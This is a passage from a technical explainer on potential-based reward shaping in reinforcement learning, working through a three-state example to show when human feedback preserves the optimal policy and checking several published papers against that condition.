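The first part is the usual constant, but the remaining sum depends on which states the agent visits. If the weight is falling, the agent gets a bonus for entering states with a high potential, because their potential is added at the old weight and subtracted at the new one. If the weight is rising, it gets a penalty instead.

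Suppose the agent is at B, the weight is 3 for this step and the next, and it then drops to 0. Going to G at once is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Alternatively, the agent can step back to A for −3, return to B for 2.7 while the weight is still 3, and then leave for G free of charge:

−3 + 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.53.

The detour is now the better choice, even though the extra reward is a difference of potentials at each step. An agent whose policy can depend on time will take the detour.

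The remedy is to put the weight inside the potential, so that the agent is paid and charged for each state at the same weight:

γw(t + 1)Φ(s′) − w(t)Φ(s).

Returning to B now earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the weight will be 0 when the agent leaves. The detour is worth −3 + 8.1 = 5.1, the same as with a constant weight, and going straight to G is again the better choice.

The simpler formula does more damage the faster the weight changes. In this example, a single lap is worthwhile only if the weight drops by more than about 2.35 in one step. A fade from 3 to 0 over a thousand equal steps leaves a bonus of 0.003 on each visit to B, which is far too small to matter. But the drop needed to make a lap worthwhile shrinks as γ approaches 1, and is only about 0.2 at γ = 0.99. A designer can also avoid the problem by changing the weight only between episodes, because the terms within each episode then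 cancel as before.

### Potentials that change over time

The corrected formula is a case of a more general result. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential itself to change while the agent learns. Their extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The number that the agent was paid on entering a state is then the number it is charged on leaving. The sum along the path cancels as it did before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). A weight that changes on a schedule is covered by setting Φ(s, t) = w(t)Φ(s).

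The timing is easy to get wrong when the potential comes from a person. Suppose a trainer raises the potential of B from 1 to 2 while the agent is there. When the agent leaves, the program must still deduct 1, the value it used on arrival. Deducting the current potential of 2 would break the cancellation. Learning from stored moves, covered in a later section, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

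Before this proof, some researchers held that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential function had settled. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one version, each state it entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the agent's distance from the goal, so on average it encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Although neither potential ever settled, agents with either kind of shaping learned the 41-step route over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, as did agents without shaping. The shaped agents took longer to learn it.

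A second test, with two agents that had to coordinate, illustrates a limit of such guarantees. With several learners, the theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies that no agent can improve on by changing its own policy alone. But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. The pair learned the best combination less than 10 per cent of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials, which changed how they explored.

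Bahrpeyma adds that the potentials must stay within fixed bounds, or the episode must end at a potential that does not depend on the last action. The result also applies only to a process whose state includes whatever the potential depends on. If a weight follows a timetable, adding the time to the state is enough. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the state would have to include those estimates too. Bahrpeyma therefore advises against claiming that such a potential preserves the optimal policy of the original task.

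### A fixed potential works like a head start

For some learners, a fixed potential has the same effect as a different set of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move, Q-learning shifts its estimate for the action towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the target that each update closes.

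Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the extra reward F, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences and learning rate, they make identical changes to their tables.

The three-state task shows why. Let the potential of B be 3 (the earlier potential of 1 at w = 3), and let the first learner start with zeros everywhere. The second then starts with 3 for both actions at B and 0 elsewhere. When the agent moves from A to B, the first learner receives a reward of 2.7 and values the next state at 0, so its error is 2.7. The second receives no reward and values the next state at 3, so its error is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. On the move to G, both errors are 7, because the first learner receives 10 − 3 and its estimate was 0, while the second receives 10 and its estimate was 3.

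Because the changes match, the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically, as long as they choose actions by the differences between values rather than by their absolute size. Such rules include always taking the best action, taking the best action except for occasional random moves, and "softmax", which chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value.

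This explains more intuitively why the optimal policy does not change. Under the usual conditions, such as trying every action in every state repeatedly, Q-learning reaches the right values whatever its initial values. A fixed potential changes those initial values, and experience gradually overrides them. A person's mistaken belief that a dead end is promising would send the agent there early on, but its influence would then fade.

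It also means that a potential can slow learning, just as bad starting values can. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. The growth is only polynomial if the values are high enough and actions are deterministic. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values instead of changing the reward.

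The proof extends to Sarsa and similar algorithms. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for learners that use a neural network instead of a table, where changing one estimate also affects others. The proof also fails when the potential changes during training because, as Devlin and Kudenko showed, starting values cannot include later changes. With live human feedback, the potential usually does change, since the trainer forms opinions while watching the agent learn. A changing potential can keep influencing where the agent explores long after the effect of different starting values would have worn off.

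### Potentials for actions

People usually judge actions, as in TAMER, rather than states. A potential on states alone can express that B is a good place to be, but it can't express which action to take there. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials on state–action pairs. In their look-ahead advice, the extra reward is

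F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The terms along a path cancel in the same way as before, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀). It now depends on the agent's first action, so the action values become

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

Good advice can therefore make the right action look worse. Suppose a person correctly recommends going to G from B, so that this pair has a potential of 1 and all others 0, and let w = 3. Going to G is now worth 10 − 3 = 7, while going back to A has a potential of 0 and is still worth 8.1. An agent that acted on these values would go back from B every time, and at A it would still prefer going to B, so it would circle between the two forever.

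To fix this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action, taking the one with the highest Q′(s, a) + wΦ(s, a). In the example, this restores the original values, 7 + 3 = 10 and 8.1 + 0 = 8.1, and the gap of 1.9 between them. The agent must use the same rule to pick the next action a′ when it updates its estimates. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states that without this correction during training, the 1999 guarantee does not extend to potentials on actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the correction as removing the potential from the learned values. This is the same operation, because the learned values contain the potential with a minus sign.

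With the correction, look-ahead advice is also equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-values. The sum Q′ + wΦ follows the ordinary update for the task reward and starts at wΦ(s, a) if Q′ starts at 0. The person's advice therefore sets the agent's initial preferences among actions, which experience with the task reward then revises.

The guarantee for potentials on actions thus holds only when the combined reward is used with the rule for choosing actions. The combined reward is not admissible on its own, so a standard algorithm that maximizes it may find a policy that is not optimal for the task. Correcting for the potential is especially difficult in algorithms that adjust a policy directly, because they may keep no table of action values to which the potential could be added back. A potential on states needs no such correction and works with any method that finds an optimal policy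 for the rewards it receives.

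## Checking whether a human reward is admissible

A designer can first check whether the human reward H is a difference of potentials, which doesn't require knowing the task reward. If it is, the 1999 theorem shows that adding H at any weight leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every task. A human reward that fails this check may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in the task at hand, and a designer who knows that task can calculate the largest safe weight.

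### Looking for a potential

The check on form is to look for numbers Φ that satisfy

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = H(s, a, s′)

for every possible transition. This is a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each state and one equation for each transition. Most tasks have more transitions than states, so most human rewards have no solution.

In the three-state task, the human gives praise of +1 for each move from A to B. Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as one the agent never leaves, which adds a fifth transition, from G to itself.

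| Transition | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0 | Φ(A) = 0 |
| G, stay | 0.9Φ(G) − Φ(G) = 0 | Φ(G) = 0 |
| A to B | 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 1 | Φ(B) = 1.11 |
| B to A | 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0 | Φ(B) = 0 |
| B to G | 0.9Φ(G) − Φ(B) = 0 | Φ(B) = 0 |

Φ(B) can't be both 1.11 and 0, so the praise is not a difference of potentials. It would be one if the trainer also subtracted 1.11 every time the agent left B, in either direction.

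People usually judge actions, which makes the equations even harder to satisfy. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the equations have no solution when the trainer scores the two actions differently. If an action can lead to several next states and the trainer scores only the action, all those next states need the same potential. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can instead use the average of Φ over the next states, because only the expected reward affects the optimal policy. The optimal policy is then guaranteed to stay the same only under those probabilities.

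### Loops and pairs of paths

It is often easier to find a contradiction by following the agent round a loop. If H is a difference of potentials, a loop of n steps that starts and ends at s has a discounted total of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). Rearranged, this gives

Φ(s) = −(total for one lap) / (1 − γⁿ).

The fraction without its minus sign is the return from repeating the loop forever. All loops through a state must therefore have the same return when repeated forever. At A, waiting forever earns no praise, while circling through B forever earns 1 / 0.19, or about 5.26. The two loops give different potentials for A, so the praise fails the check again.

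Jenner and colleagues compare paths instead. If a reward is a difference of potentials, any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps have the same discounted total. The step counts have to match because of discounting. In a task with finitely many states, the converse also holds (equal totals for all such pairs of paths imply that the reward is a difference of potentials) if the agent can stay in some state and reach every other state from it, as is true of A.

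The shortest paths worth comparing have two steps. Jenner and colleagues call two such paths with the same start and end a diamond. They call the difference between the paths' total human rewards its curl, after the quantity in physics that shows whether a force field comes from a potential. For example, an agent that starts at A can end at A two steps later by waiting twice, which earns 0, or by visiting B and returning, which earns 1. This diamond has a curl of 1, and a single non-zero curl is enough to reject a human reward.

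Passing the check on every diamond is weaker evidence. Suppose the trainer gives +1 only for going from B to G. The pair of paths just described is the only real diamond in the three-state task, and both paths earn 0. Over three steps, though, an agent that goes from B to G and stays there earns 1, while one that goes from B to A, back to B and then to G earns 0.81. Jenner and colleagues prove that checking diamonds is enough when any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state. The three-state task doesn't meet that condition because an agent can't leave G.

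The same equations explain why general approval did harm earlier. A reward of +1 on every step, forever, is the difference of potentials with Φ = −10 in every state. But the trainer's praise stops when the episode ends, so Φ(G) must be 0, not −10, and the solution fails. If the agent instead returns to the start after reaching the goal, the praise never stops and the solution holds.

A learned model of human reward will almost never satisfy the equations exactly, so a designer may want to know how far off it is. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward splits into a difference of potentials and a unique remainder, the smallest in the least-squares sense that any potential can leave. For the praise, with every transition weighted equally, the remainder is about +0.26 for each of the two moves in a lap, −0.26 for waiting, −0.03 for going to G and −0.23 for each later step there. The remainder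 therefore mostly rewards circling. Whether it does harm depends on its size, the weight on the praise, and how much task reward the agent loses by circling.

### The largest safe weight in a known task

For the second check, take a policy that is optimal for the task and keep it fixed. The return of a fixed policy is a sum of rewards, so its return under R + wH is its return under R plus w times its return under H. The same is true of its action values and hence of its advantages. Write A_R for the advantages under the task reward and A_H for those under the human reward, both for this one policy. The policy stays optimal if and only if

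A_R(s, a) + w A_H(s, a) ≤ 0

for every state and action. If the sum were positive somewhere, the agent could earn more by deviating there.

Counting only the praise, an agent that starts at A and finishes earns 1, and one that starts at B and finishes earns 0. Going back from B takes the agent to A one step later, so the human action value of going back is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

| Move | Task advantage | Human advantage | Sum at w = 2 | Sum at w = 3 |
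|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | −1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| B to G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only actions with a positive human advantage can change the optimal policy. Each of them limits the weight on the human reward to −A_R / A_H, and the smallest of these limits applies to the whole task. Here only one action has a positive human advantage, and its limit is 1.9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.11, the weight at which circling became worthwhile. For a trainer who gives +1 for every action, the human advantages are 0.81 for waiting and 1.71 for going back. The limits are then 0.9 / 0.81 and 1.9 / 1.71, both about 1.11, which matches the earlier figure. The +1 for going from B to G gives human advantages of −0.09 and −0.19, so it is safe at any weight in this task, even though it isn't a difference of potentials.

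The sum is linear in w, so if a weight is safe, every smaller positive weight is safe too. The limit of 2.11 is not safe, because at that weight going back is as good as going to G, and a policy that circles forever ties for the best. The human reward is therefore admissible only if the sum is strictly below 0 for every action that is not optimal for the task. If the task has several optimal policies, the designer should run the check on the one that earns the most human reward.

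A designer who doesn't know what the trainer will do can still find a crude limit on the weight. If human reward always lies between 0 and 1, no human advantage can exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 here. The smallest gap in the task is 0.9, so any weight below 0.09 is safe with any such trainer. At γ = 0.99 the same calculation gives about 0.001, which is so small that the human reward hardly guides the agent.

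A weight just under the limit is also risky for an agent that learns imperfectly, while a difference of potentials is not. At w = 2, finishing from A is worth 11 and circling is worth 10.53. An agent that settles for a policy within half a point of the best could circle forever and earn nothing on the task.

### The same inequality in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a policy that takes action a₁ in every state:

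(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the reward of each state. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from Bellman's equation. The reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. The condition therefore requires that a₁ lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that a leads to.

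Replacing R with R + wH turns each row into a linear inequality in w, so the same calculation as before gives the largest safe weight. The three-state task has rewards for actions, so it needs the version of the condition in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024), where a reward is feasible for a policy if no action has a positive advantage.

Admissibility needs the strict version of the inequality because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it always satisfies the non-strict version. For example, if someone gave H = −R at w = 1, the human reward would cancel the task reward, and every policy, including the task's optimal one, would satisfy the non-strict inequality.

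If the task's optimal policy is also optimal under H alone, no human advantage is positive, so H is safe at any positive weight. A trainer therefore does not need to follow any formula, as long as the behaviour that earns the most human reward over time is the right behaviour.

### What the check costs

The calculation needs an optimal policy, its task advantages and its human advantages. A designer who has the first two has already solved the task and doesn't need a human trainer. The check is therefore most useful on a small version of a task, where the designer can find out what kind of praise causes loops before training a larger agent.

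If the transitions are unknown, the designer has to estimate them from experience, and needs more samples the closer the sum is to zero. The sum for going back from B is −1 at w = 1 and −0.1 at w = 2. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so confirming that w = 2 is safe takes about a hundred times as many samples as confirming that w = 1 is.

A related estimation problem in inverse reinforcement learning is to find every reward that fits an expert's behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports that researchers have a lower bound on the samples any method needs when it can try any action in any state, and an algorithm that matches this bound. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the case where the expert's policy is also unknown. In that case, the bound grows without limit as the expert's rarest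 actions become rarer, because no finite amount of observation can distinguish an action the expert hardly ever takes from one the expert never takes.

After training, the designer can test the policy with less work by evaluating it on the task reward alone and looking for a single action that would improve it. If the agent circles between A and B, for example, going to G once shows a gain of 10. Finding such an action proves that the policy isn't optimal for the task, but the cause could be either poor training or a bad human reward. Failing to find one proves little unless the designer has tried every action.

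### Two ideal trainers

Earlier accounts of human feedback differed on whether it resembles an action value or an advantage. The check shows why this difference matters. Suppose two trainers know the three-state task perfectly, and one reports the optimal advantage of each action while the other reports its optimal action value. Both rank the actions in each state the same way, so an agent like TAMER, which just picks the action with the highest predicted human reward, would behave the same with either trainer.

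| Move | Task advantage | Human advantage if the trainer reports advantages | Human advantage if the trainer reports action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | −0.9 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | −1.9 | −1.9 | 14.3 |
| B to G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback from the trainer who reports advantages leaves the optimal policy unchanged at any positive weight w, because it widens the gaps from 0.9 and 1.9 to 0.9(1 + w) and 1.9(1 + w).

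*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for an agent that learns from the optimal advantage alone. If the highest reward available in every state is 0, the agent can always collect 0 and never more, so the best possible return from every state is also 0. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest immediate reward. The highest optimal advantage in every state is 0 by definition, so optimal advantages lead to the same optimal policies as the task reward, whatever discount factor the agent uses.

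As Knox and colleagues point out, this is the task reward shaped with the potential Φ = V*, as in the earlier example. Adding it at weight w therefore gives, in expectation,

(1 + w)R + w[γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

The first term multiplies the task reward by a positive number and the second is ordinary shaping. Neither changes the optimal policy.

The trainer who reports action values gives 8.1 for waiting, 9 for going to B, 8.1 for going back and 10 for going to G. An agent that finishes from A collects 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 in human reward. One that circles forever alternates between 9 and 8.1, for a discounted total of about 85.7. The limits on the weight are 0.9 / 6.3 ≈ 0.14 for waiting and 1.9 / 14.3 ≈ 0.13 for going back, so this feedback is unsafe above about w = 0.13, even though the trainer's values are correct. Each action value already includes the reward of 10 at G, so an agent that adds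 up action values counts that reward again on every step it delays going there.

The two reports differ by V*(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Subtracting the highest report in each state would turn the action values into advantages and remove the limit. Doing this with a real trainer requires an estimate for every action in the state, including actions the trainer has never seen the agent take.

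Real trainers may be closer to the safe case than they seem. Knox and colleagues study preferences that people give by watching two short clips of behaviour and picking the better one. They argue that people choose by how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. They report earlier work in which this model fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual assumption that people add up the reward in each clip. If so, standard methods meant to learn a reward instead learn an approximation of the optimal advantage.

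Knox and colleagues found that the errors from this approximation matter when the highest value in some state is not 0. How much they matter depends on the highest total that any loop can give. Discounting makes the three-state task fairly tolerant of these errors. A trainer who reports the optimal advantage plus 1 for every action is safe at any weight, while one who adds 2 is safe only at weights below 1.25. The tasks in the 2023 paper have no discounting, so any loop with a positive total would be worth repeating forever.

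### Every reward change that keeps the optimal policies

The inequality tests one human reward at a time. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes at once. For a task with fixed transitions and a fixed discount factor, they prove that a new reward R′ has exactly the same optimal policies as R if and only if there are numbers Ψ, one per state, such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R.

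Ψ represents the new optimal values, and the condition is Bellman's equation with the set of best actions fixed in advance. A designer could pick any Ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions to give equality, and lower the other rewards by any amount. This allows far more freedom than a difference of potentials, which must treat good and bad actions in a state alike.

For the praise at w = 1, the values Ψ(A) = 10, Ψ(B) = 10 and Ψ(G) = 0 satisfy the conditions. Going to B gives 1 + 9 = 10 and going to G gives 10, while waiting and going back each give only 9. At w = 3, equality for the correct moves requires Ψ(B) = 10 and Ψ(A) = 12. Going back from B then gives 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than Ψ(B), so no Ψ satisfies the conditions.

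Skalse and colleagues require preserving the whole set of optimal policies, whereas an admissible human reward may break ties between them. The two requirements are the same in a task with a single optimal policy, like this one.

This freedom depends on the transitions. Skalse and colleagues note that adding differences of potentials and multiplying by a positive number preserve the optimal policies in every task, while other changes that are safe in one task might not be safe in another. For example, within a fixed task, a designer can safely change the rewards for different outcomes of the same action as long as their average stays the same, and can give any reward to impossible transitions. They show that if the transitions then change for every action, these edits can make any policy optimal.

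Suppose H gives a reward of 1,000 for ending up at A after choosing "go to G" at B. H passes the check because this never happens in the original task. But after the swap of actions described in the first section, the agent collects 1,000 on every lap. A human reward that passes in a simulator may therefore fail on a real robot that sometimes slips.

### Designing a reward instead of checking one

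*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses "admissible" in another sense, for a policy that takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. A designer lists the permitted actions, for example for safety reasons, and then changes the task reward as little as possible so that the agent keeps to them and still does well on the original reward. Every policy that scores within a small amount ε of the best under the changed reward must be admissible, which leaves some room for imperfect learning.

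Finding the lowest-cost change is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Approximating it is also hard. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to guarantee a cost within a factor of √((|S||A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This holds even when the designer ignores performance on the original task and only wants to rule out the forbidden actions.

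The design problem is hard because the permitted actions can combine into exponentially many policies, and the designer has to find the one that the agent can be steered towards with the smallest change to the reward. Making the agent adopt one given policy is much easier, and earlier researchers had efficient methods for a version of that problem. Checking a given human reward against a known optimal policy is easier still, since it takes only one inequality per action, so the hardness result does not apply to it.

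The design problem is also easy when actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose a state has a forbidden action worth 5 and a permitted one worth 4, and the permitted action must end up worth 0.2 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the forbidden action to 4.4 and raises the permitted one to 4.6. For general tasks, Banihashem and colleagues search for a good target policy step by step, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the policy that requires the smallest change.

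### A penalty for taking the wheel

Published claims that a human reward preserves the optimal policy don't always pass these checks. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to drive a simulated car through a left turn across traffic and through a traffic jam. The task reward was 10 for success and −10 for a collision, with smaller terms for speed or smooth steering. A person could take over the controls at any time, which added a penalty of −10 on the first step of the takeover. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that this penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, provided that a person always steps in when the next state would be unacceptable.

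The proof gives each unacceptable state a potential of −10/γ and every other state a potential of 0. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, −10/γ is about −10.53. The proof then checks only two of the four kinds of move, those from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one and those from one acceptable state to another.

| Move | Reward from the potential | Reward the program adds |
|---|---|---|
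| Acceptable to acceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable to unacceptable | −10 | −10 |
| Unacceptable to unacceptable | +0.53 | 0 |
| Unacceptable to acceptable | +10.53 | 0 |

A difference of potentials would give back the penalty when the car left the unacceptable state. The program never does this, so the penalty fails the form test. If an unacceptable state ends the episode, there is no later move on which to give the penalty back. But then the potential of the final state no longer cancels, and the definition Skalse and colleagues use requires that potential to be 0.

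The two rewards also differ when the person steps in and keeps the car out of the unacceptable state. The potential would give 0 for that step, but the program gives −10 and stores it with the person's corrective action.

Leaving out the refund can change the optimal policy. Suppose an overcautious trainer in the three-state task penalises each move to B by 10, as much as the goal is worth. Finishing from A then earns −10 + 9 = −1, so the best policy is to wait at A for ever. With a refund of 10 / 0.9 on leaving B, the penalty and the refund cancel, and finishing is worth 9 again. The second check also shows that the penalty is too large without the refund. At a penalty of 1 per move, waiting has a human advantage of 0.1, so the limit is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is below the trainer's penalty of 10.

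Wu and colleagues' conclusion can still be right for another reason. If people never step in while the car follows an optimal policy, that policy collects no penalties, and deviating from it can only add some. No human advantage is then positive, so the policy stays optimal in that task at any penalty weight. Whether this condition holds depends entirely on the person's judgement. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem assumes unchanging judgement, which is hard to maintain because people tire, differ from one another and can't reliably classify states made of camera images.

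The experiments don't test the theorem. The full algorithm learned much faster than the algorithms it was compared with, but two of those also used an intervention penalty, and a model imitating a person made the takeovers so that the runs would be comparable.

### Dividing a score among words

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model trained on human preferences gives a single score once the text is finished. To give earlier feedback, Koo and colleagues estimated how much each token contributed to that score. One of their methods, SHAP, hides different combinations of tokens and averages how much each token changes the score.

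In their example, "I like apples" scores 2.1, and its three words contribute about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17 of that. In their proof, the potential of an unfinished text is the sum of the contributions so far, multiplied by a weight. There is no discounting, so the difference between two successive potentials is the new token's weighted contribution. They conclude that the token rewards are a difference of potentials and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

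A potential must depend only on the current state, which here is the prompt and the tokens so far, but SHAP needs the finished text. Koo and colleagues give "I like" a score of 0.9 when the last word is hidden. If the model had stopped there and received that score, the same method would credit "I" with 0.35 instead of 0.32. The state after "I" is the same in both cases, but its supposed potential depends on what the model writes later.

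The potential also does not cancel at the end. Without discounting, the extra reward along a path adds up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and here Φ(end) is roughly the score of the whole text times the weight. Different texts therefore receive different amounts of extra reward in total, which shaping is meant to avoid.

In this case the mistake is harmless, because those totals are proportional to the original score. An agent that receives the score of 2.1 in three instalments ends up with the same total as one that receives it all at once. The ranking of finished texts therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy from the prompt onwards. But the total is unchanged only if γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the last of 500 tokens counts for less than one per cent of a reward on the first, so the agent would gain by writing texts whose early tokens get the credit.

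The formula in the paper also needs care because it multiplies each token's contribution by the score of the whole text, so the contributions add up to roughly the square of the score. With half the weight on this part and half on the original score, a text that scores −4 would receive 8 − 2 = 6, while one that scores 2.1 would receive only about 3.3. The procedure that Koo and colleagues ran avoids this by converting the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, then dividing the score according to those shares. The total is correct as long as the program adds the undivided part of the score only once.

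## Building a potential from human feedback

A designer can use human feedback to set the potential Φ instead of adding it directly to the task reward, which removes the need to check the feedback for loops. The program then computes the extra reward as γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Because this is a difference of potentials whatever feedback the person gives, bad feedback can slow the agent's learning but can't change the optimal policy. How much good feedback helps depends on whether people can convey how promising a state is, which is different from judging what the agent just did.

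### What a good potential does

As shown earlier, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is 9 at A and 10 at B in the three-state task. With this potential, an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally in every state.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "reward horizon" for how far ahead an agent has to look. A task has a horizon of H if planning H steps ahead reveals the best first action in every state the optimal policy visits, and if the rewards aren't too noisy for the agent to tell. The three-state task has a horizon of two, because both actions at A give a reward of 0 on the first step. The ideal potential reduces the horizon to one. Laud and DeJong proved that the number of episodes a simple learning algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the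 total number of states.

They also trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning. The walker took 1,400 episodes to average 11 metres when it received a shaping reward after every action, 2,700 when it received the average of that reward every 5 actions, and 4,500 when it received the average every 15 actions. Without shaping, it took 7,000 episodes. The experiment varied the delay of the feedback but not its form, so it shows the benefit of a short horizon rather than of potentials in particular.

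*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal values, which nobody has in advance, with the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. Learning provably converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.05 when γ = 0.9. On 40 Atari games, a factor of about 2 worked best overall, far outside that range. This method needs no human, but it can only reuse what the agent has already found. If the estimates in the three-state task start at 0, they and the potential stay at 0 until the agent first reaches G, whereas a person can supply a nonzero potential before then.

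That potential can be rough. Course notes from MIT (2022) recommend basing it on the reasonable guess that states closer to the goal are more valuable. In the three-state task, looking one step ahead is enough to choose the best action whenever Φ(B) is greater than Φ(A) and Φ(A) is below about 11.1. If the potentials are 1 at A and 2 at B, waiting at A earns −0.1 and moving to B earns 0.8. At B, going back to A earns −1.1 and going to G earns 8.

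### Scores for states

The most direct source of a potential is a person who rates states. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out that any reward term that depends only on the state can serve as a potential. The person still rates states, but the program rewards the agent for changes in the score instead of for the score itself.

The scores have to distinguish between neighbouring states. If a person can only label states good or bad, they may label both A and B good, giving each a potential of 1. The agent then receives an extra −0.1 whether it waits at A or moves to B, so it can't learn from this reward which state is better.

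In a large task, a person can rate only a small fraction of the states, so a model has to predict ratings for the rest. As long as the model is fixed and its only input is the state, its output is a potential, even if its predictions are poor. If the input also includes the action or the time, one of the extensions described earlier is needed to guarantee that the optimal policy doesn't change.

### Demonstrations

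People who find it hard to put a number on a state may still be able to do the task. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) turns recordings of a person doing the task into a potential.

First, they recorded the states the person passed through, and made the recordings equally long by cutting them or repeating the last state. Next, they applied an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't need to know the transitions. It describes each state by a list of features and finds one weight per feature, so that the weighted sum is high in states like those in the recordings. Finally, they used that sum as Φ. They call this static shaping, because the potential doesn't change during training. In their second version, dynamic shaping, they treat the sum as a reward and convert it into a potential on state–action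 pairs, which is learned and changes during training. The next section explains this conversion.

A potential should resemble a value, so using a recovered reward as one is a shortcut. In the three-state task, inverse reinforcement learning could correctly recover a reward of 10 for reaching G and 0 for everything else. Used as a potential, that reward would give A and B the same number and offer no guidance between them. The shortcut works better when the recovered reward is spread along the demonstrator's route and rises towards the goal.

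The first test was a maze with a reward of −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for reaching the goal. The paper's first author recorded ten deliberately imperfect demonstrations of 328 to 353 steps. The second test was a version of the video game Super Mario Bros., with 27 state variables, 12 actions and a new random level in every episode. The comparison included an earlier method, similarity-based shaping, whose potential for a state–action pair depends on how closely the pair resembles one in the demonstrations.

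| Agent | Maze: episodes to beat the demonstrator | Maze: total reward over 150 episodes | Mario: episodes to beat the demonstrator | Mario: total reward over 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 110 | −152,000 | 11,000 | 20.1 million |
| Static shaping | 90 | −94,000 | 10,000 | 22.3 million |
| Dynamic shaping | 115 | −113,000 | 4,000 | 25.7 million |
| Similarity-based shaping | 136 | −160,000 | 12,000 | 22.3 million |

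Static shaping did best in the maze, and dynamic shaping did best in Mario. Suay and colleagues suggest that the second learner in dynamic shaping may generalise better in a complex task. In the first maze episode, however, the agent with static shaping scored about −8,000 on average, while the agent without demonstrations scored −3,700. The agent with static shaping caught up well before the end.

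Final scores in the maze didn't differ significantly between the agents. In Mario, both new methods matched the final performance of the agent without demonstrations. When Suay and colleagues shortened the Mario recordings from 953 states to 500 or 100, the agent using dynamic shaping collected less reward during training, but its final performance didn't change significantly. This is what one would expect if demonstrations affect only how fast an agent learns.

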